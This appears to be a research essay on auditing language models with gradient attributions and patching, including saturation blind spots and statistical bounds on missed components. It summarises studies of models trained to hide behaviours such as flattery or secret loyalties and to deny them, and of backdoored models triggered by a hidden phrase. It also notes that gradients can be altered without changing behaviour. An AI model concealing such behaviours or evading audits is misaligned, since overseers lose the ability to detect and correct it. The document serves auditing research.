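A decision tree is a series of if-statements, so its exact output has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. If the trained networks had computed their rules as exact if-statements all the way to the logits, gradients would have been useless. The results suggest that the networks learned smoother versions of the rules, in which the logits change even while the answer stays the same.

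Averaging over examples probably helped too. Suppose a rule tests whether a number between 0 and 100 exceeds 50, and the gradient is noticeable only within 10 points of that threshold. A random input falls in this range a fifth of the time. The probability that at least one of ten inputs does is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, and GPT-5.1 receives the scores for all ten. An auditor who has to explain one particular decision has only the scores for that input.

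None of the rules in *Pando* requires the model to select the larger of two fields, an entry at a given index or the third item in a list. The test descriptions also use fixed wording, so each field always appears in the same place. *Pando* is therefore good evidence about learned thresholds, but it doesn't test routing by rank or position. A small change would add such a test by making the rule depend on the second number in each description and varying the order of the fields between descriptions.

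### Audits of hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the larger benchmark for finding hidden behaviours, doesn't help settle the question because none of its internal tools was a gradient attribution over the input. The researchers built 56 models with behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties, trained them not to confess, and had an AI investigator look for the behaviour. The internal tools were steering vectors, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, which describe activations in words. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, which uses a second model to write varied text for the target to continue.

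Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that produced accurate evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator, because the investigator underused them or couldn't separate the signal from the noise. A correct attribution can fail to help for the same reasons.

Backdoors are a harder case for gradients because the input that triggers them is normally absent. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that continue an English prompt in French or German when it ends with a particular three-word phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase can't score it using attributions on ordinary prompts, because attributions only score words that are in the prompt.

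Even when the trigger is known, a part of the model that responds to it may not control the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues trained two kinds of sparse autoencoder on data with extra examples of the French trigger. Both produced features that perfectly distinguished triggered text from other text, and only removing the candidate features revealed how much their effects differed. Removal lowered the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points with one kind of autoencoder, but by no more than 6 with the other.

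### Are saturated steps the most reliable ones?

The strongest argument for worrying about false negatives is that gradients fail when a softmax saturates. The saturated steps are presumably things the network has learned to do reliably, so they may be some of its most important structure. A reader raised the saturation problem in the comments on a LessWrong post about attribution-based parameter decomposition, which uses gradients for a different purpose. The method, described in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and uses gradient attributions to decide which components are active for each input.

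The earlier example with two positions supports this concern. The less certain choice, at a score gap of 1, gets a gradient about 4,300 times as large as the near-certain choice at a gap of 10. An auditor would want the larger gradient on the near-certain choice, since a behaviour such as refusing requests from unauthorised users matters precisely because the model follows it almost every time.

A network can behave reliably without every gradient vanishing. The models in *Pando* all answered more than 95% of validation examples correctly, and gradients still identified many of the fields those models used. A saturated attention head also passes nearly the full gradient to the value it reads. The argument that reliable behaviour makes gradients vanish is strongest for steps that affect the output only by choosing between alternatives. Nobody has measured what share of a large model's reliable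 behaviour depends on such steps.

One reply in the thread was that gradient attributions, especially integrated gradients (IG), are almost identical to the effects of removing each component. The method's developers added that removing components one at a time had made little difference in their early tests, mostly on a hand-coded network. But they expected that pure gradients wouldn't be enough for larger models or other architectures.

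The successors to the method dropped gradient attributions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) trains a function to predict an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. It then multiplies each component by a random number between $g$ and 1. Training penalises high values of $g$ and any change in the network's output, so a component can get a low $g$ only if shrinking it changes the output little.

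Random ablation can detect a saturated choice. Suppose one component supplies the whole score gap of 10, and its predicted importance is 0, so it is scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1. Any factor below 0.29 brings the winner's weight below 0.95, so about 29% of the random changes have a visible effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to language models trained on natural text and adds adversarially chosen ablations to catch effects that random ones might miss.

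### What verification leaves unchecked

A more practical reply to the saturation argument is to rank the model's parts by gradient, which takes little compute, and then patch the top-ranked ones, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. But this removes only false positives, and patching every part is the only way to be sure of finding every false negative.

Suppose a model has 20,000 parts, 20 of them have large effects, and 17 of those are among the top 200 by gradient. Patching the 200 confirms the 17 and rules out the other 183. The final list has no false positives, but it omits three parts, and the patching results give no evidence of them. Patching the next 200 finds a missing part only if it ranks in that group, and a query that feeds into a saturated softmax can rank near the bottom.

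Kramár and colleagues' remedy is to patch random subsets of the low-ranked parts. Each run includes every part with some fixed probability $p$, patches all the chosen parts at once and records the total effect. A part's estimated effect is the average over runs that included it minus the average over runs that didn't:

$$\hat I(n)=\bar I_{\text{with }n}-\bar I_{\text{without }n}$$

Every run therefore provides some information about every part. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the size of each part's effect,

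$$\theta_n=|\hat I(n)|+t\,s_n$$

where $s_n$ is the standard error of the difference and $t$ depends on the chosen confidence level. If the two averages are 0.30 and 0.27 and the standard error is 0.01, the bound at 99% confidence is about 0.03 + 2.33 × 0.01 = 0.053. The highest bound among the low-ranked parts limits how large a missed effect could be.

Two tests on Pythia-12B applied this procedure to all the parts outside the top 1,024. In the first, the procedure found the largest missed effect fairly early. The second had no large missed effect, and the bound kept tightening as the number of runs grew. Because the second test averaged over many prompt pairs, the procedure took much less compute per pair than patching the top 1,024 parts.

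The bound assumes that the effect of patching several parts is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Redundant parts violate this assumption. Suppose two parts back each other up, so that patching either alone changes nothing but patching both changes the output by 1. The random subsets then give each part an estimated effect of $p$, because a run that includes one of them includes the other with probability $p$. At $p=0.1$ the estimate is 0.1, whereas patching parts singly gives zero. An audit that averages over prompts may also miss a part that matters on only one prompt, because its average effect may be low. Kramár and colleagues saw a few parts that responded only to one particular name.

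### What 300 clean results prove

A simpler check is to draw low-ranked parts at random and patch them one at a time. Suppose an auditor tests 300 parts and none has a large effect. If a share $q$ of all the low-ranked parts had large effects, the probability of this result would be

$$(1-q)^{300}$$

This falls to 5% at $q\approx 0.01$, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the missed share is at most about 1%. But 1% of 20,000 low-ranked parts is 200, which could be more parts than the whole circuit behind the behaviour contains.

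More testing lowers the limit slowly:

| Parts patched out of 20,000, none with a large effect | Large effects that could remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 58 |
| 5,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 4 |

To rule out even a single missed part with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to patch 19,000 of the 20,000.

Sampling where the auditor suspects large effects is more efficient than sampling everywhere. If the auditor suspects a group of 2,000 queries and keys, finding no large effects in a sample of 300 is consistent with at most 18 in the whole group. Recomputing the softmax with the query-key fix is a first step for the same group that takes little compute.

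Testing random single patches limits how many parts the screen could have missed, without assuming that effects add up. With that assumption, testing random subsets also limits how large the biggest missed effect could be. Both limits depend on the prompts, so if no prompt makes the model use its hidden rule, both tests can miss every part involved in the rule.

### Checks an auditor can run

The first check is to change the input by a realistic amount and run the model again. In the earlier policy model, with oversight low, logging off and a risk estimate of 90, raising the risk to 91 does not change the answer, but lowering it to 60 does. Zhong and colleagues use this kind of check to decide which fields are relevant. They resample one field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and count it as relevant if the answer changes more than 1% of the time.

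*Pando* doesn't let its auditor make such changes, because it is designed to compare tools on the same ten examples. A real auditor who can compute gradients can also run the model, and with only ten fields has little reason not to test them all directly. Gradients are more useful for narrowing down thousands of words or internal parts.

Finite changes also work when the auditor has access only to a model's outputs. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) measures how sensitive the output is to each input token without using gradients. Language models usually pick words at random according to their probabilities, so two runs on the same input can differ. The auditor therefore has to compare many outputs from before a change with many from after it.

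Changing one field at a time misses redundancy here too. Suppose a model answers yes when logging is off *or* the user is unauthorised. If both are true, changing only one of them leaves the answer at yes. Ten fields have only 45 pairs, so an auditor can also test changing every pair.

To check whether position affects the answer, the auditor can reorder parts of the input whose order shouldn't matter. With ten fields, moving the first field to the end nine times in a row gives ten orders, counting the original, and puts every field in every place once. If the answer changes, position affects it in a way that scores for the words alone don't describe. If the answer stays the same, that is weaker evidence that position doesn't matter, because these ten orders are a tiny fraction of the possible ones and keep most neighbouring fields together.

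For IG, the auditor should also run the completeness check with increasing numbers of points. That check doesn't apply to the gradient scores in *Pando*, which are lengths of derivatives and don't have to add up to any particular total.

Using several baselines can show where a switch lies. Suppose only the risk estimate differs between the baseline and the policy example, and the model's output changes sharply at a threshold of 70. With a baseline of 80, the risk estimate gets a score near zero because the path never crosses the threshold, while with a baseline of 60 it gets credit for the whole change in output. Either score alone could mislead, but together they show that the threshold is between 60 and 80.

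These checks matter most when the auditor has reason to distrust the model's supplier, because a model's gradients can change arbitrarily while its behaviour stays the same (Srinivas and Fleuret, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*).
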